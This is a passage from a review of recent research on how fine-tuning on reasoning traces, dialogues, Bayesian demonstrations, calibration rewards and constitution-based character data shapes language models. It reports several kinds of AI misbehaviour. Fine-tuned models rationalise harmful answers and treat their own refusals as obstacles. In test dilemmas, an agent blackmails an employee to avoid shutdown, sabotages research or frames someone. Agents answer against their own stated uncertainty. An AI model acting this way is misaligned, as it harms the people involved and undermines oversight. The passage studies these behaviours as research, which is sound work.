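In these experiments, reinforcement learning always followed fine-tuning on the traces and used the same puzzle as the test. The results of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether fine-tuning on traces, without reinforcement learning, improves reasoning about other subjects.

The discouraging study is *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a computer program to generate 10,000 school-style arithmetic problems with solutions from templates and invented facts. They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on the solutions, and trained copies of the same models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. On new problems of the same kind, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score from 2% to 77% and the larger model's from 14% to 77%.

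The harder test was HotpotQA, a set of real questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia passages. For example, one asks about the towns that merged into a Japanese district, which it identifies only as the namesake of an electronics chain. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. The smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.36 before training, 0.40 after fine-tuning and 0.48 after reinforcement learning. The larger model, with 1.7 billion, scored 0.59, 0.58 and 0.67 at the same stages.

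Kabra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on solutions failed to teach models to combine facts, while reinforcement learning succeeded. Their evidence is stronger for the smaller model than for the larger. When they rewarded the models only for putting the answer between the right markers, the smaller model's score rose to only 0.38, but the larger model's rose to 0.64. More than half of the larger model's gain from reinforcement learning could therefore come from better answer formatting. The smaller model's gain of 0.04 from fine-tuning is also uncertain, because each score has a standard error of about 0.02.

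There is better evidence that reinforcement learning improved the reasoning itself. Some of the other test questions had known answers to their intermediate steps. As training continued, the smaller model's traces contained more of these intermediate answers, although the reward depended only on the final answer.

The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence against reasoning stories than it first appears. The solutions came from templates, so they went straight through the arithmetic without showing anyone making a mistake, checking a result or changing approach. A model could learn few general habits from them.

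Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, used traces that did show these things. Qwen3-32B wrote long solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. They fine-tuned several base models on these solutions alone and tested them on other subjects as well as mathematics. After one pass through the data, the models were much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere, and they had become worse on some tests. After eight passes, most of the scores that had fallen had recovered and risen above their starting point. Researchers who tested the models after only one pass could have wrongly concluded that the training didn't transfer.

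Over the same period, the models' answers first became extremely long, repeatedly pursuing unproductive approaches. Later they became shorter and more accurate, and the correct ones contained more self-checking. The models seem to have copied the length of the traces before they learned to use their content. Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps, a model trained on 2,500 examples eight times scored 60% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 47% for one trained on 20,000 examples once.

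The researchers also varied the training text. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, in per cent:

| Training text | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics, full traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Same problems, final solutions only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Same problems, short human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
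| Countdown, full traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

The training texts in the second and third rows had the same problems and final solutions, but only one set included the exploration. The difference is like that between watching Alan Schoenfeld work on an unfamiliar problem and reading the finished proof in a textbook. Most of the benefit disappeared without the exploration, although the full traces were also much longer and so gave the model more text to learn from.

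In the last row, training on Countdown traces raised scores on science questions by 9 percentage points, even though Countdown involves hardly any knowledge beyond simple arithmetic. A habit such as checking or backtracking could plausibly explain the gain, because little else in the traces could have been useful for science. But Ren and colleagues had no group that trained on Countdown solutions without the exploration, so part of the gain may have come from learning to write at length before answering.

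The same traces did much less for some other models. After the Countdown training, InternLM2.5-20B's score on a mathematics test rose only from 53.7% to 54.5%, though it gained more on some other subjects. When Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the full mathematics traces, the largest gained most. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or became worse on every test, while still writing very long answers. Kabra and colleagues' models were no bigger than this, so their poor transfer may have been due to their size as well as to the plainness of the solutions.

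Fine-tuning sometimes works better than reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 14-billion-parameter model, with the same problems and number of updates, and fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests. But the methods used different amounts of computation, and reinforcement learning depends heavily on how researchers design the reward, so this result doesn't settle which is better in general.

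Training on exploratory traces also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, often after justifying the answer with phrases such as "for educational purposes". This kind of rationalising appeared in 67% of responses after training on the full mathematics traces, 31% after training on final solutions only, and 6% before training. The result concerns conduct rather than the quality of reasoning, but Ren and colleagues suggest a cause that matters for reasoning habits too. A model that has learned to keep looking for a way round obstacles may mistakenly treat its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle.

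### Traces that make no sense

If models learn habits from traces, it should matter whether the steps in a trace make sense. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this by damaging traces in various ways. They began with 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests, in per cent:

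| Traces used for fine-tuning | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

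Traces with wrong answers were nearly as useful as correct ones, as in the Countdown experiment. Most of the small difference comes from a competition exam with only 30 questions, on which the model trained on wrong answers got three fewer right. The model also learned from traces in which most of the digits were random, so that a line might state that 1 + 1 = 3. It could already do arithmetic before this training, and it apparently learned from the traces how to move from a first attempt, through an objection, to a second attempt.

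The shuffled traces support this interpretation. They contained the same steps as the originals, but a doubt might now come before the claim it was about. The model trained on them learned to use words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" without learning what they are for. More than 92% of its answers began with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider. When the researchers instead deleted two-thirds of the steps from the training traces, the model used such words 45 times as often as before training, but its score fell to 53.5%.

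The claim in the paper's subtitle, that structure matters and content doesn't, goes too far. Random digits throughout the traces destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. Replacing a step with one from another problem also changes the trace's content as well as its structure. A more careful conclusion is that a competent model can learn from traces with many local errors, as long as each step still builds on the one before.

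An experiment with mazes challenges even that conclusion. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find a path through a grid. Their traces were logs of A\*, a standard search algorithm. At each point A\* explores the cell with the lowest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Because the algorithm has exact rules, a program can check every line of a trace, which nobody can do with pages of ordinary language.

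A model trained on 500,000 mazes with only their solutions solved 10% of new mazes of the same kind. A second model, also trained on the correct search logs, solved 80%. A third, trained with the logs randomly swapped so that each maze had a different maze's log, solved 83%. With another type of maze, which could contain loops, the model trained on correct logs solved 56% and the one trained on swapped logs solved 89%.

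The models trained on correct logs learned a good deal about the algorithm. On mazes without loops, 98% of their correct solutions followed a valid log. But on mazes with loops, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56% to 89% while the share of correct solutions with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%. A model can therefore become more accurate at a task while following the procedure demonstrated in its training text less reliably.

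It isn't clear why irrelevant logs help. Room for extra computation before the answer may not explain it, because meaningless filler gave Llama the same kind of room in the Countdown experiment and didn't help. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from consistency, because accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the logs and recovered when they swapped nearly all of them.

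Consistency may also explain the conflict with Li and colleagues' result. Each swapped maze log was still coherent, although it described the wrong maze. When Li and colleagues brought in steps from other problems, they mixed pieces of many solutions in a single trace. Their model could also already reason in ordinary language, so incoherent text had more to damage.

The maze result means that higher accuracy after training on traces is weak evidence that a model has learned to reason as the traces do. It doesn't rule out that models learn habits from reasoning stories, because an A\* log shows a fixed procedure and has no character who notices a mistake.

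### The same mathematics as a dialogue

Researchers can also test what the form of a text contributes by presenting the same material in several forms. This is difficult because the person or model rewriting the text usually adds something to it.

The largest gains come from a method that adds a lot of text to each document. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to write out how an expert might think carefully about a document, and added the result to the end of the document. They then trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on ordinary documents and the other on documents with these thoughts. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the first model scored 19.2% and the second 50.1%. Because the thoughts used up many of its tokens, the second model was trained on only about a third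 as many documents.

This result shows that the thoughts helped more than the additional documents they displaced would have. The benefit may not have come from their form as an expert's train of thought, because they also contained explanations that the documents lacked. The model that wrote the thoughts had been trained on the traces of a strong reasoning model, so some of that model's ability could have been passed on through the text. To separate the effect of the form from that of the explanations, one would have to attach the same explanations to the documents as plain notes.

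Another result supports Gandhi and colleagues' idea that earlier text affects what later training can achieve. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both of their models on the same 2 billion tokens of reasoning traces and other examples. The model that had started with thoughts then scored 35% on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 1% for the model that had started with ordinary documents. The researchers also reported gains after adding thoughts to the midtraining of existing models, but the comparison models weren't trained on the extra 100 billion tokens, so the gains may have come from the additional text rather than the thoughts.

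An earlier study, *MIND* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), had better controls. It used a Llama model to turn pages from OpenWebMath into seven kinds of conversation, such as a lesson with a teacher and a student, a debate, or two students working together. It then continued pretraining a model with 7 billion parameters in separate runs, each on a different version of the text. Every run used the same number of mathematical tokens, and one used pages that had only been rephrased.

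The model scored 13.0% on GSM8K after training on the original pages and 11.7% after the rephrased ones, so having a capable model rewrite the pages was not enough to help. Conversations between a teacher and a student raised the score to 22.7%, and conversations in which people solved a problem together raised it to 24.7%. These gains didn't depend much on using a powerful model to write the conversations, since joint problem-solving conversations written by a far smaller Llama model produced a score of 22.4%.

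Conversations between two professors were the exception. They raised the score only to 13.5%, and the average over all the tests was slightly lower than with the original pages. Akter and colleagues noticed that the professors explained little, because each assumed that the other already understood. Their conversations were also the closest in wording to the original pages. So having two speakers take turns was not enough by itself, and the other conversations probably helped because someone in them needed an explanation.

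Conversations that differed more from the original pages didn't always raise scores more, though. Those between an expert and a layman differed most, but they raised the GSM8K score only to 17.7%, and only the professors' conversations produced a smaller gain. On general knowledge tests, they produced better results than any other single style. Akter and colleagues suggest that explanation is enough for such tests, but that mathematics also requires people in the conversation to work on the problem themselves. This is consistent with Ren and colleagues' experiment, in which exploration was important, but the differences between styles come from single training runs, so some may be due to chance.

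Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, came closest to comparing forms directly. They fine-tuned the same two small models as Gandhi and colleagues, using either dialogues or monologues that covered the same problems and reached the same correct answers. Each dialogue began by describing its speakers, who then took turns working on the problem, so the dialogues had characters of a sort. All the models then had the same reinforcement learning on Countdown.

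Both models improved faster when they had trained on dialogues rather than monologues. After 40 steps, Qwen solved about 38% of puzzles if it had trained on dialogues and 28% if it had trained on monologues. Llama started more slowly, solving 11% with dialogues and 5% with monologues after 70 steps, but by step 150 it solved 40% and 18%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure itself caused the improvement.

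The experiment doesn't quite establish this. The dialogues were meant to include questions, objections and rival suggestions, while the monologues were conventional solutions in one voice. Kim and colleagues' example of a monologue moves directly from one correct step to the next. The dialogues and monologues therefore probably differed in how often they showed someone doubting a result or changing approach, as well as in the number of speakers. Gandhi and colleagues' traces didn't use multiple speakers, yet training on them was enough for Llama to match Qwen. So dialogue can't be necessary, and it may have helped here mainly because disagreement is a natural way to introduce a check. To test that, Kim and colleagues could have written monologues in which a single thinker raises the same objections in the same order.

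Without fine-tuning on dialogues or anything else, Qwen eventually reached about 58% through reinforcement learning with a reward that depended almost entirely on correct answers. This was close to the 60% that Gandhi and colleagues had found. By then its output included self-questioning and disagreement with itself, and at one stage it used "we". For Qwen, the dialogues seem to have sped up the development of habits that reinforcement learning would have produced anyway. Llama rarely showed such habits at the start, so it stood to benefit more from the dialogues.

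The benefit may extend beyond number puzzles. Kim and colleagues took models trained on Countdown dialogues and used reinforcement learning to train them to distinguish true political headlines from fabricated ones. These models improved faster than models without the dialogue training. The comparison had no monologue group, so the advantage may have come from seeing worked reasoning of any kind.

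## Experiments on models trained to copy an uncertain reasoner

Puzzles and mathematics problems have definite answers, so experiments with them can't show whether a model learns to match its beliefs to incomplete evidence. Researchers have tested this with a task in which even an ideal reasoner is often wrong at first, because the early evidence is too limited to determine the answer.

### Updating a belief

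Suppose an assistant books flights for a user who prefers either cheap flights or fast ones, and at first considers both equally likely. Offered one cheap flight and one fast one, a user who prefers cheap flights picks the cheap one with probability 0.9. A user who prefers fast flights picks it with probability 0.3. If the user picks the cheap flight, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the user prefers cheap flights:

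(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The assistant then starts the next round from 0.75. A second choice of the cheap flight raises the probability to 0.9, while a choice of the fast flight lowers it to 0.3. The order of the choices doesn't matter, since a fast choice followed by a cheap one also gives 0.3.

### Two teachers

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) built a larger version of this problem. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A simulated user has one of five attitudes to each feature, from a strong preference for low values to a strong preference for high ones. Excluding the user who is indifferent to all four features leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible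 users.

One choice reveals only a little about a user's preferences. A user who turns down a $100 flight with two stops for a $750 non-stop flight may want a short journey, dislike stops, or even like high prices, as some of the simulated users do. The researchers wrote a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts with all 624 possible sets of preferences and rules out those that don't fit the user's choices. It then recommends the flight that best suits the average of the remaining preferences. On new sets of flights, it was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

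Language models did much worse. Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, scored 37% after both one round and five, while random guessing would score 33%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much stronger model at the time, reached 51%. People who played the assistant improved from 39% to 47%, and many seemed to rely on a simple rule such as always picking the cheapest flight.

The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma and two other small models on 6,240 five-round conversations. In one version, the assistant in the conversations already knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. In the other, the recommendations came from the Bayesian Assistant, and about 40% of them were wrong, mostly in the early rounds. These are the models' scores after five rounds, in per cent:

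| Test | Model | Untrained | All-knowing teacher | Bayesian teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
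| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

The teacher that was often wrong produced the better student in every row of the table. The models trained only on flights, so the other two tests measure transfer. The hotel test measures near transfer, because it has the same structure as the flight test but different features. The shopping test is less similar, because it uses descriptions of real products and the researchers couldn't list every preference a shopper might have. Models trained on shopping still did better on that test, at 81% to 84%. All three tests involve recommending something to a user who then gives feedback, so they can't show whether the training would help a model update its beliefs about a medical diagnosis or Nadia's kettles.

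### Why honest guesses teach more

The example with cheap and fast flights suggests an explanation. After one cheap choice, the probability that the user will pick the cheap flight next time is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75

In a quarter of such conversations, the all-knowing teacher therefore recommends the fast flight, based on information that the model doesn't have. The Bayesian teacher recommends the cheap flight every time, because it has the same evidence as the model. A model could in principle learn the right policy from either teacher, but the all-knowing one gives it conflicting examples. These conflicts may not be the whole explanation, because they should matter less as the number of examples grows, yet Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they trained on more conversations.

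Mistakes alone don't seem to help. The researchers made the all-knowing teacher recommend a wrong flight at random 40% of the time, to match the Bayesian teacher's error rate, and Gemma reached only 45%. The Bayesian teacher's errors are useful because they are what a careful reasoner would conclude from the evidence so far. The reasoner's approach was also what helped in the number puzzle experiments, where training on traces with wrong answers worked as well as training on correct ones.

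An author who knows how a story ends can make every hunch succeed, and so is like the all-knowing teacher. The flight experiment suggests that a character should instead believe what the evidence supports at each point, even if that sometimes turns out to be false. Nobody has tested whether this result also holds for stories.

Some of the gain must have come from getting better at turning known preferences into a choice. When the researchers gave the untrained Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, it still recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. But the trained model also improved from 57% after the first round to 76% after the fifth, which it could do only by learning from the user's choices. The untrained model showed no such improvement, even over 30 rounds.

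The trained Gemma was also more accurate than its teacher, the Bayesian Assistant, when simulated users chose against their preferences between 10% and 60% of the time. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that users never do this, so a single such choice makes it permanently rule out the user's true preferences. This matters in practice because only about 60% of real people's choices in the study matched the preferences they had stated. Even so, untrained models already did fairly well with real people, most of whom like cheap flights, but the models didn't improve from round to round.

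### Beliefs inside the model

Two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen, suggest in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that language models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". A model's recommendations alone can't establish this, because it might use a shortcut to make the same recommendations. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of the models from the flight experiment.

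Gemma agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations in 84% of cases after Bayesian teaching and 69% after learning from the all-knowing teacher. Changing the order of the user's earlier choices had no significant effect on either version of the model, as Bayes' rule requires. When the Bayesian-trained version disagreed with the Assistant, it tended to favour the Assistant's second choice over its third. It also tended to be less certain when the Assistant was less certain, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the other version. The training conversations never stated how sure the teacher was, so the model must have learned this from the pattern of recommendations.

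The researchers then trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to estimate the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the user before the last round. They measured the gap between the estimated beliefs and the correct ones, where zero is a perfect match. Treating all preferences as equally likely would leave a gap of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. The gap was 0.25 for the Bayesian-trained model and 0.40 for the other trained model, while probes of the untrained model barely improved on the equal-likelihood baseline. In both trained models, the beliefs became readable around the middle of the network's 42 layers.

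A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the models used these beliefs. They replaced part of a model's internal activity with a pattern typical of a particular belief, such as the belief that the user strongly prefers short flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the Bayesian Assistant's would have changed, and stayed the same when it wouldn't. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the other 0.52, so only the first clearly acted on the inserted belief.

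Next, they swapped beliefs between the models. Inserting the Bayesian-trained model's patterns into the other model raised its score from 0.52 to 0.61, and the reverse swap lowered the Bayesian-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. The Bayesian-trained model therefore seems both to have better beliefs and to use them better, since the other model didn't catch up when it received them. But a pattern may work less well in a model that didn't produce it, which could account for some of the remaining gap.

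Another test, which didn't involve moving anything between models, supports the same conclusion. The researchers used a probe to read each model's beliefs, then calculated which flight to recommend based on them. For the Bayesian-trained model, these calculated choices matched the Bayesian Assistant's 86% of the time, hardly more often than the model's own choices did. For the other model, they matched 78% of the time, compared with 69% for its own choices, so it had learned more about the user than its recommendations showed.

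These results come mainly from Gemma. Inserting beliefs had a smaller effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen, even though Qwen's recommendations had also improved. The researchers also chose where to insert the patterns by testing the Bayesian-trained Gemma, which may have put the other model at a disadvantage. There is good evidence that one small model learned to form and use approximately Bayesian beliefs about flights, but it is too narrow to support a general claim about language models.

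### What the conversations leave out

The training conversations are demonstrations that show what the assistant recommends but never why. They have no plot and none of the thoughts a reasoning story would contain, such as "that choice surprised me, so I was probably wrong about the price".

Qiu and colleagues came closest to testing the value of showing the reasoning steps when they trained Gemma on the Bayesian Assistant's estimates of the user's preferences. Gemma recommended flights with 55% accuracy after training on the estimates alone, 76% after training on the recommendations alone, and 78% after training on both. Adding the estimates to the recommendations therefore helped very little, although there was little room for improvement because the Bayesian Assistant itself reached 81%. An estimate also contains only the result of a reasoning step, such as that the user probably dislikes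 stops, and not the choice that showed this.

The researchers trained no model on Bayes' rule stated in words, so the experiment can't show whether demonstrations work better than a rule. Prompting the untrained Gemma to think step by step, with hints about how to reason, hardly changed its accuracy. This is weak evidence against teaching rules, because a hint in a prompt differs from training on many explanations of a rule. A better test would add one group of models trained on explanations of how to infer preferences from choices and another trained on stories in which an assistant works out those preferences.

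The results may also depend on the models, which were small and didn't reason in words before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how well newer models update their beliefs, using twenty questions and a simulated science problem about invented proteins. Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities when a formula could give them, and came close on harder problems when they could run code. Strong models therefore no longer need to copy a Bayesian to update correctly. But the test questions asked for probabilities directly, so they did not measure whether a model updates its beliefs unprompted when a user mentions something new mid-conversation.

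### Training models to state their confidence

A related norm is that people should express as much confidence as their evidence justifies. Researchers call a model that meets this norm calibrated. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence is often too high, and traces attempts to train models to state their uncertainty back to the early 2020s.

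Ordinary reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, the average reward works out as

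*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting its real chance of being right. The reward also rises with *p*, so the model can't gain by choosing a bad answer and accurately reporting no confidence in it. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, reporting 60% earns 0.36 on average and reporting 100% earns 0.20.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both of the necessary passages from two-thirds of them. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's stated confidence and its share of correct answers.

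| Training and instructions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same, told to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Reward includes confidence, told not to analyse | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Reward includes confidence, told to analyse | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Telling the model to think about its uncertainty helped a little, and training it with the new reward helped far more. The instruction is something like giving a rule, though only in a prompt. Calibration also improved on subjects that weren't in the training (last column), but an average error of 0.21 is still large.

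Damani and colleagues also tried training on worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, they fine-tuned one model on 500 solutions, each with an analysis of its uncertainty by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This reduced calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy also fell, from 51% to 44%. They suspect that the fine-tuning erased some of what the model had learned. The result suggests that a small number of examples can improve a model's calibration while lowering its accuracy, so an experiment with reasoning stories should measure both.

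Other methods differ mainly in how they set the target. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses fine-tuning with a similar squared penalty, and *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also rewards accurate confidence. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) instead has the model answer the same question several times and derives the target from how much the answers vary. All of these methods train the model on a score or a target number, so none of them tests whether it could learn to be honest about doubt by reading about someone who is.

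### Acting on a stated belief

A model that states its uncertainty accurately may still ignore it when answering. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that search for evidence in visual games. In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the model can lift cups before it answers. After finding that the cylinder isn't under cups 1 and 3, a model might write that cups 2 and 4 are both possible and then answer "cup 4". On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the model had listed several possible answers, it still gave a final answer 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

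The researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on the evidence. At each turn, a program calculated which answers were still possible. When two cups were still possible, guessing received a large penalty even if the guess was right, while lifting another cup received almost none. After this training, the models answered prematurely on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns. Their accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points across three models and three sets of tests, two of which the training hadn't included. Rewarding only correct final answers, with a similar learning method, lowered average accuracy by 1 point.

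As in the flight experiment, the models learned more from feedback based on the available evidence than from feedback based on the truth. This comparison is less well controlled, because the evidence-based reward also came on every turn, while the truth-based reward came only at the end of a game.

Sin and colleagues also rewarded one model only for stating the right set of possible answers. Its accuracy stayed at 25% on the games it had trained on and fell on the other two sets of tests. The successful training made the models keep looking for evidence while they were unsure, but didn't consistently make their stated beliefs more accurate. Similarly, when Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on estimates of the user's preferences, its stated beliefs improved more than its recommendations. If stories work similarly, a character who says she is unsure should also look for more evidence, as Nadia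 does when she checks how the surveyors chose the owners.

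## Experiments on models trained on principles, demonstrations and stories about conduct

Developers have tested training language models on stories mainly as a way to improve conduct, for example to make a model less likely to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. A model can behave well without weighing any evidence, so these experiments can't show that stories improve reasoning. They are still relevant because some of them compare demonstrations with and without reasons, or test the effect of adding stories to other training text, and such comparisons are rare in research on reasoning habits.

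### Explaining rules to a model

Most of this work is a form of character training, which is meant to give the assistant persona stable values and ways of thinking. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Open Character Training* as a critical part of how the large developers train their models, and note that those developers haven't published the full details. The target traits include curiosity and open-mindedness, which are close to reasoning habits.

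Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have in a document it calls a constitution. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that the company used to train Claude on a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, and now tries to teach Claude why it should act in certain ways.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain why they limit their use of strict rules. Such rules are predictable, make violations easier to recognise and make the model harder to manipulate. But nobody can write a rule for every situation, and a model that follows a rule rigidly may defeat the rule's purpose. They therefore keep strict rules mainly for cases where a mistake would have severe consequences, and try to explain even those. Elsewhere they describe what Claude should take into account, in the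 hope that Claude will understand a situation well enough to work out the rules itself.

As part of their argument, Askell and colleagues predict that Claude would learn more than the rule if a developer trained it always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this isn't in the user's interest. Claude may infer that it is the kind of entity that protects itself first and helps people second, and this could affect its behaviour in very different conversations. The same prediction follows from the persona account, and reasoning habits could spread in the same way. A model trained to add a warning about uncertainty to every answer, including the answer to 7 × 8, might learn that the assistant avoids blame, and then hedge when somebody needs a clear answer. The constitution contains no experiments that test the prediction, but Anthropic published such experiments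 about four months later.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested models with fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent that reads a company's email has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him by threatening to expose the affair. The other two main tests gave the agent a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Opus 4 had chosen blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Most of the new experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across the three tests.

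The researchers think that the model read the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story usually would. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Its earlier safety training seems to have improved its conduct as Claude more than its conduct as AI characters in general.

The researchers first tried training on dilemmas similar to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of dilemmas and responded to each, and the researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted the temptation. For another version of this dataset, they added an instruction to the prompt when Claude responded, then deleted the instruction before training. The best instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans.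 Claude discussed ethics and values more in the responses it wrote with this instruction.

| Training text | Approximate size | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with fuller reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

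The AI behaved well in every example in the second and third rows, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from something else in the responses. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. They got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 examples in each dataset, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

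The researchers quote one response from each dataset, and both give reasons, so the experiment doesn't quite compare demonstrations with reasons to demonstrations without them. In the plainer response, an AI that inspects ships refuses to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity, but it spends most of the response on why the rival is dangerous. In the other, the AI points out that changing performance data would be falsification, accepts that the comparison it faces is unfair, and plans to object through proper channels. The instruction asked for particular values as well as careful thought, so the improvement could come from either.

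The last row of the table is more surprising. In this dataset the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice in a chat, whereas in the tests the AI itself has to act, using tools. In an example the researchers chose at random, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure because it doesn't know the grid well enough. It asks why an automated response in 2019 cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests that the approval process may be causing the delay, rather than the limit itself. These good reasoning habits are the closest thing in the study to the subject of Nadia's story.

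Claude also produced this dataset, in six steps:

1. It divided the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, it invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. It drafted the user's message.
4. It reviewed the message and improved it.
5. It wrote a response, following an instruction to act in line with the constitution.
6. It reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response.

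Leaving out the fourth step raised misbehaviour to 2%, which could be due to chance. Leaving out the sixth, the rewriting, raised it to 19%, so training on the first drafts was hardly better than no training. Those drafts answered the same questions as the final responses and already came from a capable model that had been told to follow the constitution. The experiment doesn't show why the rewriting helped. The final responses may have contained better reasons, expressed Anthropic's values more consistently or gone into more detail.

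On an automated audit that covers many other kinds of misconduct, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice also did better overall than either model trained on test-like dilemmas. Results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggest that training on cases that resemble a test may generalize poorly. Its training included such dilemmas and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

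Training on advice seems to have changed how the model reasoned in the blackmail test as well as what it did. Models that choose blackmail often go straight from their goal to the most effective threat. In the researchers' example, the model trained on advice lists five options, including raising legitimate concerns with managers, considers the consequences of each, and decides to accept the shutdown. This looks like a habit of considering alternatives, but a single example can't show how common the habit was. The researchers also didn't test whether the model considered more alternatives on questions with no ethical content.

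### Constitution documents and stories

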